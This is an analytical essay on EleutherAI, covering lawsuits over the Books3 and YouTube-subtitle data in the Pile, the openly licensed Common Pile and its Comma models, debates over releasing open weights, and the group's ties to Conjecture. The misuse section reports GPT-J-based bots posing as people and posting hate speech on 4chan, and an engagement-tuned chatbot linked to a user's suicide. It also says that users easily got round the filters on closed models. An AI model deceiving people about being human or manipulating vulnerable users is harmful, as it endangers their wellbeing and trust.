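In July 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got Books3 taken offline with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under this US law, a website can generally avoid liability for material its users post if it removes it on request. The Eye stopped hosting the Pile, and EleutherAI began removing disputed datasets. By 2024 the Pile was gone from its original site, though people could still get it through file-sharing services.

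On 17 October 2023, Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, and other authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI in New York. They accused EleutherAI of knowingly adding pirated books to the Pile and of still distributing them through its website. The Pile's datasheet lists The Eye as the host, so it is unclear what people could still download from EleutherAI's site by then. The plaintiffs had stronger evidence that EleutherAI knew what it was publishing, because EleutherAI had documented it. Their weaker claims are that English Wikipedia is among the Pile's "unlicensed" works, although Wikipedia's licence allows reuse, and that every output of a model trained on their books infringes their copyright.

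EleutherAI was a defendant for just over ten weeks. The court-records service PacerMonitor shows that it left the case on 28 December 2023. *Huckabee v. Bloomberg*, a summary by the law firm BakerHostetler, says the authors dropped their claim without prejudice. They could therefore sue again within the usual three-year limit on copyright claims, and no judge considered whether EleutherAI had infringed.

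The claims against Meta and Microsoft moved to California. Huckabee later gave up his claim against Meta permanently, while others joined a larger case, as Akin Gump reported in *Further Consolidation of Meta Copyright Cases in California* (2024). Bloomberg is still fighting the New York suit. In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss it, saying she could not decide on fair use without "a robust factual record", according to Law360's *Huckabee et al v. Bloomberg L.P. et al*. The two sides have until February 2027 to gather evidence, so a decision on whether Bloomberg was allowed to use Books3 probably won't come soon.

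A second dispute concerned YouTube subtitles. In July 2024 Wired reported that Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic had trained models on the Pile's subtitles from thousands of videos. This dataset was much smaller than Books3, but EleutherAI was more directly responsible for it because its members had scraped the subtitles themselves, using an unofficial tool. The Pile paper acknowledged that YouTube's terms did not allow this.

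Authors also sued Nvidia in March 2024, Anthropic that August and Apple in September 2025, alleging that each company had trained models on pirated books, including those in Books3.

### What the courts have decided

In the most relevant ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup found that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the remaining claims over the pirated copies. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. The settlement doesn't bind other courts.

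Another California judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them.

The first appeals court to rule on the subject, however, sided with the copyright holder. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a win for Thomson Reuters over Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from the Westlaw legal database to build a rival search tool, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Mills takes this to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That seems too broad, because the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according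 to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision as a disservice to fair use.

The next important ruling may come from New York, where authors and publishers are suing OpenAI. In a brief supporting them, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright holders, argued that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use, even if the training is transformative.

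### Was it legal to give the books away?

None of these rulings settles EleutherAI's position, because none was about a group that published whole books for anyone to download. Distribution is a separate right under US copyright law, so a court could accept that training GPT-NeoX-20B was fair use and still find that publishing Books3 was not. The argument that the use is transformative is also weaker for publication, because people who download Books3 get the books themselves rather than model weights produced by training on them.

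EleutherAI's non-profit status would help its defense, but probably not enough. In 2023 a federal court in New York held that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, had infringed copyright by scanning and lending complete books, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Except for a period early in the pandemic, the Archive tried to lend only as many copies as libraries owned, while EleutherAI set no limit. EleutherAI's best argument would be that people downloaded the Pile to train models, not to read novels, which would make lost sales hard to prove. Still, distributing Books3 probably infringed US copyright.

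US law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work whose owner registered it in time. If 10,000 of the books in Books3 qualified, the minimum would be $7.5 million, more than twice EleutherAI's annual budget.

### EleutherAI's case for open data

Biderman and her colleagues defend public datasets mainly by arguing that research needs them. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, the 2025 announcement of its new dataset, lists memorization, privacy, bias and training dynamics as subjects that nobody can study properly without access to training data. The Pythia experiments support the argument for public data, but not for including pirated books. Most of the pronoun experiment, for instance, could have used any large body of English text.

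Pirated books matter for research into models already trained on them. Writers have also benefited from the openness that Biderman described to the Senate forum. In August 2023, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic used Books3 to identify authors whose books had been used to train AI models. Huckabee and colleagues relied on his work and quoted the Pile paper and Meta's description of its Llama models as evidence. Without those disclosures, the authors might never have known whom to sue.

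EleutherAI argues that the lawsuits have drastically reduced what developers disclose without meaningfully changing where they get their data. It also says that researchers at some companies blame the lawsuits for work they cannot publish. Being sued over a disclosure plausibly makes companies disclose less, but they had other reasons too. In March 2023, months before book authors first sued it, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's training data.

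The claim that data gathering hasn't changed was already a little too strong in June 2025, since Bloomberg had promised to leave Books3 out of later models. It looks weaker since Anthropic's settlement. The Copyright Alliance also says there are now robust markets for licensing training data, although its members would profit from them. Companies that pay for some text may still be taking other text without paying.

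The authors' main complaint was that companies were using their books to build valuable products, and nobody had asked or paid them. In their view, disclosure didn't answer this complaint, because a list of stolen books is useful to the owners but doesn't make publishing the books acceptable.

### The Common Pile

In June 2025 EleutherAI and researchers from more than a dozen other institutions released the Common Pile, 8 TB of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which Biderman co-wrote with 26 others, accepts much of the writers' case. It says that creators rarely give explicit consent to training on their work, and it cites an estimate that paying for pretraining data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

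Their standard is the Open Definition, under which anyone may use, change and share a work for any purpose. It allows Creative Commons licences that require only credit, or credit and sharing on the same terms, but not licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. The 30 sources include scientific papers, government documents, patents, code and almost 300,000 public-domain books, compared with 196,640 documents in Books3.

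The hardest part was establishing who had the right to license a text. People sometimes repost a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant, which the paper calls licence laundering. A program that checks only the label will accept it. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used only sources where they were confident the copyright holder had supplied the licence, and rejected several existing collections, including a set of YouTube transcripts.

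They also hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original, openly licensed speech, and transcribed 1.1 million videos. They searched 52 snapshots of the web for pages with Creative Commons markers. Because a page may carry such a marker for one photograph but reserve all rights in the text, they manually reviewed the 1,000 largest sites and kept only those that licensed all their content.

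An open licence on a dataset, such as the Pile's MIT License, doesn't cover the documents inside it. Large web collections like Hugging Face's FineWeb also have open licences, but whoever wrote each page still holds the copyright.

Kandpal and colleagues warn that the new dataset may include some copyrighted works that were reposted under an open licence without permission, and that its public-domain government reports can quote books still in copyright. Many licences also require credit. A dataset can list the authors whose work it contains, but nobody can yet reliably tell which of them influenced a given sentence from a model. Someone who chose an open licence in 2010 probably wasn't thinking of language models, even if the wording permits training on the work.

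### How well do models trained on it perform?

Kandpal and colleagues first compared datasets by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. They used a filtered version of the Common Pile that repeats its better sources. This version beat three earlier openly licensed datasets on every test and the Pile on most. FineWeb did best on most tests, but the Common Pile led on two that draw on school and academic knowledge. The Common Pile's weakest results were on tests of everyday common sense, including HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a plausible continuation of a text. HellaSwag performance depends heavily on training text about hobbies, sports and personal life, which the Common Pile has little of.

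They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, and compared them with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

| Model | Training text | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1, MPT and others | Ahead on over half the tests, and far ahead on code |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2, OLMo Twin, DeepSeekLLM | About level overall, with strong results on code |

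These are fair comparisons, but the rival models date from 2023 and 2024. For reference, the team also included Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, which beat both Comma models on most tests. The Common Pile could not easily support a training run of that length. Even for 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and they expect a better mixture would have helped.

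EleutherAI concludes that the common belief that unlicensed text drives performance is unjustified. It attributes FineWeb's lead to a much larger pool of text, which lets its makers keep only the best. That may well be right, but the pool is larger because it includes unlicensed text. Even if copyrighted prose has no special quality that models need, a developer who excludes it has less to choose from. EleutherAI expects the gap to shrink as libraries and archives digitize more public-domain works, and the 0.1 in its dataset's name indicates that it plans larger versions.

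### What the new dataset cannot undo

The Common Pile doesn't remove the copies of Books3 that are still circulating, pay the authors whose books were copied, or change the models trained on the original Pile, including GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia. Huckabee and colleagues argue that the books have become a baseline for all the defendants' future models, but that is not true of a model trained from scratch on other data. The Comma team even built a new tokenizer so that no part of the process relied on unlicensed text.

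The Common Pile cannot replace the Pile for research, though. Anyone who wants to repeat the Pythia experiments exactly also needs the text of Books3, which is now available only from unofficial copies.

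## Did open release spread dangerous capabilities, and what did the ties to Conjecture show?

EleutherAI cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them, just as it cannot recall the copies of Books3. Critics worried about capability proliferation, the spread of AI abilities to more people, including those who would misuse them. People did misuse GPT-J, and at least one case may have contributed to a death. Critics also said the group sped up AI development in general, which is much harder to test.

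### The case for release

In a 2021 post, EleutherAI gave three arguments for building and releasing a model like GPT-3. The post is in the group's name and mentions Connor Leahy, who then led EleutherAI, in the third person. It is evidence of what the group thought under Leahy, but only indirect evidence of what Biderman thought.

The first argument was that some safety research needs the weights of a large model. Interpretability work requires the model itself, and some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, appear only in larger models. EleutherAI also thought that the first AI to transform society might be just a scaled-up version of existing designs, so studying those designs early would be useful preparation. The group was confident that models the size of GPT-3 could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed.

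Second, EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that a simple method worked. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. EleutherAI also guessed that the worst 1% of dangerous actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. It saw no way to keep the technology from them, so it thought it best to let everyone else study it.

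Third, EleutherAI argued that society needed defences against mass-produced falsehoods even if language models were kept secret, since troll farms were already cheap. It called the models a "Photoshop for text" and accused large companies of security theatre for selling access to their models while claiming credit for safety.

The first two arguments conflict. EleutherAI wrote that "just about anyone" could build such a model, but then researchers would hardly have needed the group to release one. If they did need it because they lacked money and hardware, so did people with bad intentions and no budget. The argument that withholding a model is futile works for governments and large companies but not for a lone scammer. EleutherAI gave no calculation for either of its 99% figures.

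EleutherAI did rule out releasing a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, because no one could know what such a system might do. The group didn't explain how it would decide whether to release models between those two sizes.

This reasoning suited GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were weaker than GPT-3, but it doesn't suit the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Willison (2026) thought the release of one of them, Kimi K3, showed that open-weight models could match the best closed ones. The developer of such a model can't point to an equally strong model that people have long used without harm, and volunteers with borrowed computers couldn't easily build their own. The Photoshop comparison is also weaker now, because these models can carry out long tasks on their own and Photoshop can't. The research argument has held up better, since stronger models give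 safety researchers more to study.

Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, makes a newer and more cautious case for them in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It accepts that they carry real misuse risks and that nobody can undo a release. It proposes to test each model, judge whether the outside world is ready for it, and release in stages.

### What people did with GPT-J

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. As The Gradient (2022) recounts, he had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a board on the website 4chan where many users express racist and antisemitic views. He then ran bots on the same board that posed as people and wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days.

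Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face. The company first restricted access and then disabled it, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and some had reposted it elsewhere. Kilcher had tested the model with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, and stressed that it was slightly more truthful than GPT-3 on a standard test. But in the multiple-choice part of that test, all these models did worse than random guessing. According to The Gradient, fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more.

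Kilcher argued that nobody had shown a concrete harm that someone couldn't have caused with GPT-J or the older GPT-2, which OpenAI had released. The Gradient replied that a ready-made hate-speech model saves work for anyone who knows some programming but little about AI. Both points seem right. GPT-J probably made the posts more convincing than GPT-2 would have, but Kilcher could have run much the same stunt without EleutherAI.

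In a more serious case, reported in 2023, a Belgian man in his thirties with two young children died by suicide after talking for several weeks to a chatbot called ELIZA. He had become very anxious about the environment. His widow said he would still be alive without those conversations, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023). The headline was wrong to name ChatGPT. ELIZA came from a company called Chai, which had built its model on GPT-J.

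Some commenters blamed EleutherAI as well as Chai, because EleutherAI had released GPT-J without the safety training that ChatGPT has. But EleutherAI published GPT-J more than a year before ChatGPT existed, and the model was trained to continue text, not to act as a companion. Chai had used one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make its chatbot more engaging. The technique uses people's preferences to steer how a model answers.

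Chai's co-founder Rianlan told Motherboard, whose report is in the AI Incident Database, that it "wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model" and that Chai had done all the work of making the chatbot more emotional and fun. His account is more credible than a denial would be because he was accepting blame. EleutherAI did not design the product, though its free model made it easier to build. By 2022 Chai could have switched to one of Meta's open models.

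The third case is the least certain. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a paid tool for writing scam emails and malicious code, supposedly based on GPT-J. The claim about GPT-J came from the tool's sellers, who had a reason to exaggerate.

Biderman is not an author of GPT-J, and she does not appear to have answered these cases one by one. In her 2023 Senate statement, she argued more generally that acceptable use depends on circumstances a developer can't know in advance, so the developer should tell whoever deploys a model as much as possible about its limits and biases. This information helps a careful company but does nothing to restrain careless use. Kilcher's own documentation for GPT-4chan, for example, strongly recommended against deploying the model in the real world without strict limits, but he had already deployed it on 4chan.

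### Putting a number on the harm

People who worried that AI could cause a catastrophe were often more concerned about the pace of progress than about hate speech. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, turned down an application from Leahy because it thought EleutherAI mostly did capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. It was interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

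In a 2022 comment on the forum LessWrong, someone who had interviewed Leahy, probably the podcaster Michaël Trazzi, tried to add up the good and the harm. His unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as much harm as the paper did. He gave an 80% range for each of eight effects.

| Effect | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting researchers in scaling up models | −0.1 | −0.025 |
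| Future open models built with EleutherAI's infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in current AI methods | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Giving both groups a place to talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **3.275** |

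He took the two sums as an 80% range for the total and concluded that EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm, while admitting that probability doesn't work this way. Adding the ends would be correct if all eight effects turned out well or badly together. If they are independent, good results for some will often offset bad results for others, so the total will vary less.

Suppose each range is the middle 80% of a bell curve. The best guess for the total is the sum of the eight midpoints, about 1.14. For independent effects, the distance from there to either end of the new range is the square root of the summed squares of the eight half-widths:

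$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.0375^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.375^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.225^2} \approx 0.84$$

The 80% range is then about 0.3 to 2.0. The estimated chance that EleutherAI did more harm than good is about 4%, compared with about 25% if the effects move together.

The better arithmetic seems to favor EleutherAI, but the inputs are still uncertain. Nobody knows how much harm the GPT-3 paper did, or how much of that harm an active chat server offsets. Halving his estimate of each of the four benefits lowers the best guess from 1.14 to 0.09. An optimist would also tend to err in the same direction on every line, so the errors are less independent than the calculation assumes. He had spent three hours talking to Leahy, and he counted the founding of Leahy's company Conjecture among the benefits.

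He also defended the people who carried on, asking whether anyone could really have told volunteers not to publish a model they had spent months building. Another commenter replied that this described very well how people contribute to catastrophic risks. The reply is fair, because it is better for a group to decide in advance what would make it stop than to decide when the work is nearly finished. EleutherAI's only public limit was far beyond anything it could build.

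### Biderman on open-weight risk

Biderman told the Senate forum that closed models are not safe and that their dangers are just hidden. She said the filters on popular commercial models were much better at making the models look safe than at making them safe, and that users easily got around the filters. Companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested those limits.

All of this is a reason to distrust closed models, but it doesn't make open ones safer. A company that discovers misuse of its closed model can improve a filter, close an account or withdraw the model, but none of these works on weights people have already downloaded.

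She has also questioned the evidence that language models help people make biological weapons, and opposed licensing rules that would burden non-profits. Legal and auditing costs that a large company would barely notice could take up much of EleutherAI's budget. She still took the bioweapons risk seriously as a research problem, and the Deep Ignorance filtering study was her idea.

Child abuse imagery is the only clear case Biderman has seen for keeping a model closed. Stephen Casper, a lead author on Deep Ignorance, has also drawn attention to people using downloadable image generators to make sexual images of children and of adults who never consented. Because making such images takes little money or skill, this misuse is evidence against the assumption that a few sophisticated actors do nearly all the damage. It isn't evidence against GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B, which produce only text.

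In June 2023, Biderman said on a podcast, "In a sense, we got really lucky, because it wasn't that dangerous" (quoted in the 2026 collection *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck, EleutherAI, Open Source, AI Safety*). She was probably referring to EleutherAI's early models. If so, she was less sure of the decision to release them than the group had been in 2021, when it said it was "quite certain" that release would do more good than harm.

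By August 2026 she sounded more worried. She said that she had long expected faster progress than most people and that the recent pace had surprised even her. She also said that if the goal was to make the world as safe as possible, people should not be developing frontier models, "just full stop". This is weak evidence that she wants a ban, because she was describing what safety alone would require, and the collection leaves out the host's questions and whatever she said next. The remark applies to closed laboratories as much as to open ones. EleutherAI could accept it without changing course because the group had stopped trying to build the biggest open model years earlier.

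In the same interview she said that the way to a safer world was to make AIs less agentic, meaning less able to act on their own. She still defended wide access, at least in cybersecurity. She saw no reason to believe it would help attackers more than defenders in the long run, and said that giving defenders these tools improves security on average. That may be true, but attackers can do a lot of damage in the meantime. A staged release can give defenders a model first, which would provide the benefit she describes without giving attackers access at the same time.

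### Conjecture

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022 as an AI safety company, with a policy of withholding findings that might be dangerous. Leahy became its chief executive, and the following year he also joined the board of the new EleutherAI institute. Holding both roles exposed him to an obvious charge of inconsistency, as did the company's policy for both him and Black, who had become known for releasing large models openly.

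Leahy had changed his mind about open release before. In 2019 he made his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it, until people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, persuaded him that this would set a bad precedent. A year later he helped start a project to build an open GPT-3.

He denies that Conjecture marked a deep shift in his beliefs. When someone described it that way, he replied that EleutherAI, at least while he ran it, had never held that everything should be released in all circumstances. He said it had released specific models for specific reasons, had never advanced the frontier, and had delayed or withheld some discoveries because they seemed hazardous. He added that Conjecture was stricter and had a level of security that a volunteer community couldn't manage. The other writer removed the phrase about changed beliefs.

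EleutherAI's 2021 post supports much of this, since the group stated there that it would not release a vastly larger model. Outsiders can't check what the group held back. Conjecture's policy depends on secrecy, which is still in tension with the post's third argument, where EleutherAI rejected secrecy as a form of security. The two positions can be reconciled, because hiding a model is pointless once everyone knows how to build it, but hiding a new method may delay others from using it. EleutherAI didn't make that distinction in 2021, so people understandably thought Leahy had changed his mind.

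The connection shows less about Biderman. She did not found Conjecture, and the institute released Pythia in full after Leahy joined its board, so Conjecture's policy evidently didn't govern the institute's work. Biderman does not appear to have answered the charge of inconsistency directly.

She did join one online argument about Conjecture, over the grant that the Long-Term Future Fund had refused. A member of the fund wrote that Leahy had given a misleading account of the refusal by telling people that Open Philanthropy, a separate and much larger funder, had turned EleutherAI down because it would not pay for "pre-paradigmatic" alignment research, meaning work in an area without settled methods. According to the fund member, Open Philanthropy had never considered a grant to EleutherAI. One of Open Philanthropy's employees also served on the fund and had taken part in the fund's decision.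 The fund member believed that Leahy kept repeating the story after someone had corrected him.

This is one person's recollection. Leahy could easily have confused two funders that shared a staff member, although that would not explain repeating the mistake after being corrected.

Biderman replied by describing her own dealings with Open Philanthropy, which had recently recommended the three-year, $2.6 million grant for interpretability research. She and Nora Belrose, the institute's head of interpretability, spent about half an hour explaining their research and another half-hour on their plans. She found the process very easy and sensed no dislike of EleutherAI or rule against pre-paradigmatic research. She called the anecdote largely beside the point and at one stage deleted it as off-topic.

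Her experience shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund EleutherAI by 2023. It doesn't show what the fund told Leahy earlier, but it fits the fund member's version slightly better than Leahy's. The fund had said it would consider alignment research by the same people, and interpretability is often counted as alignment research.
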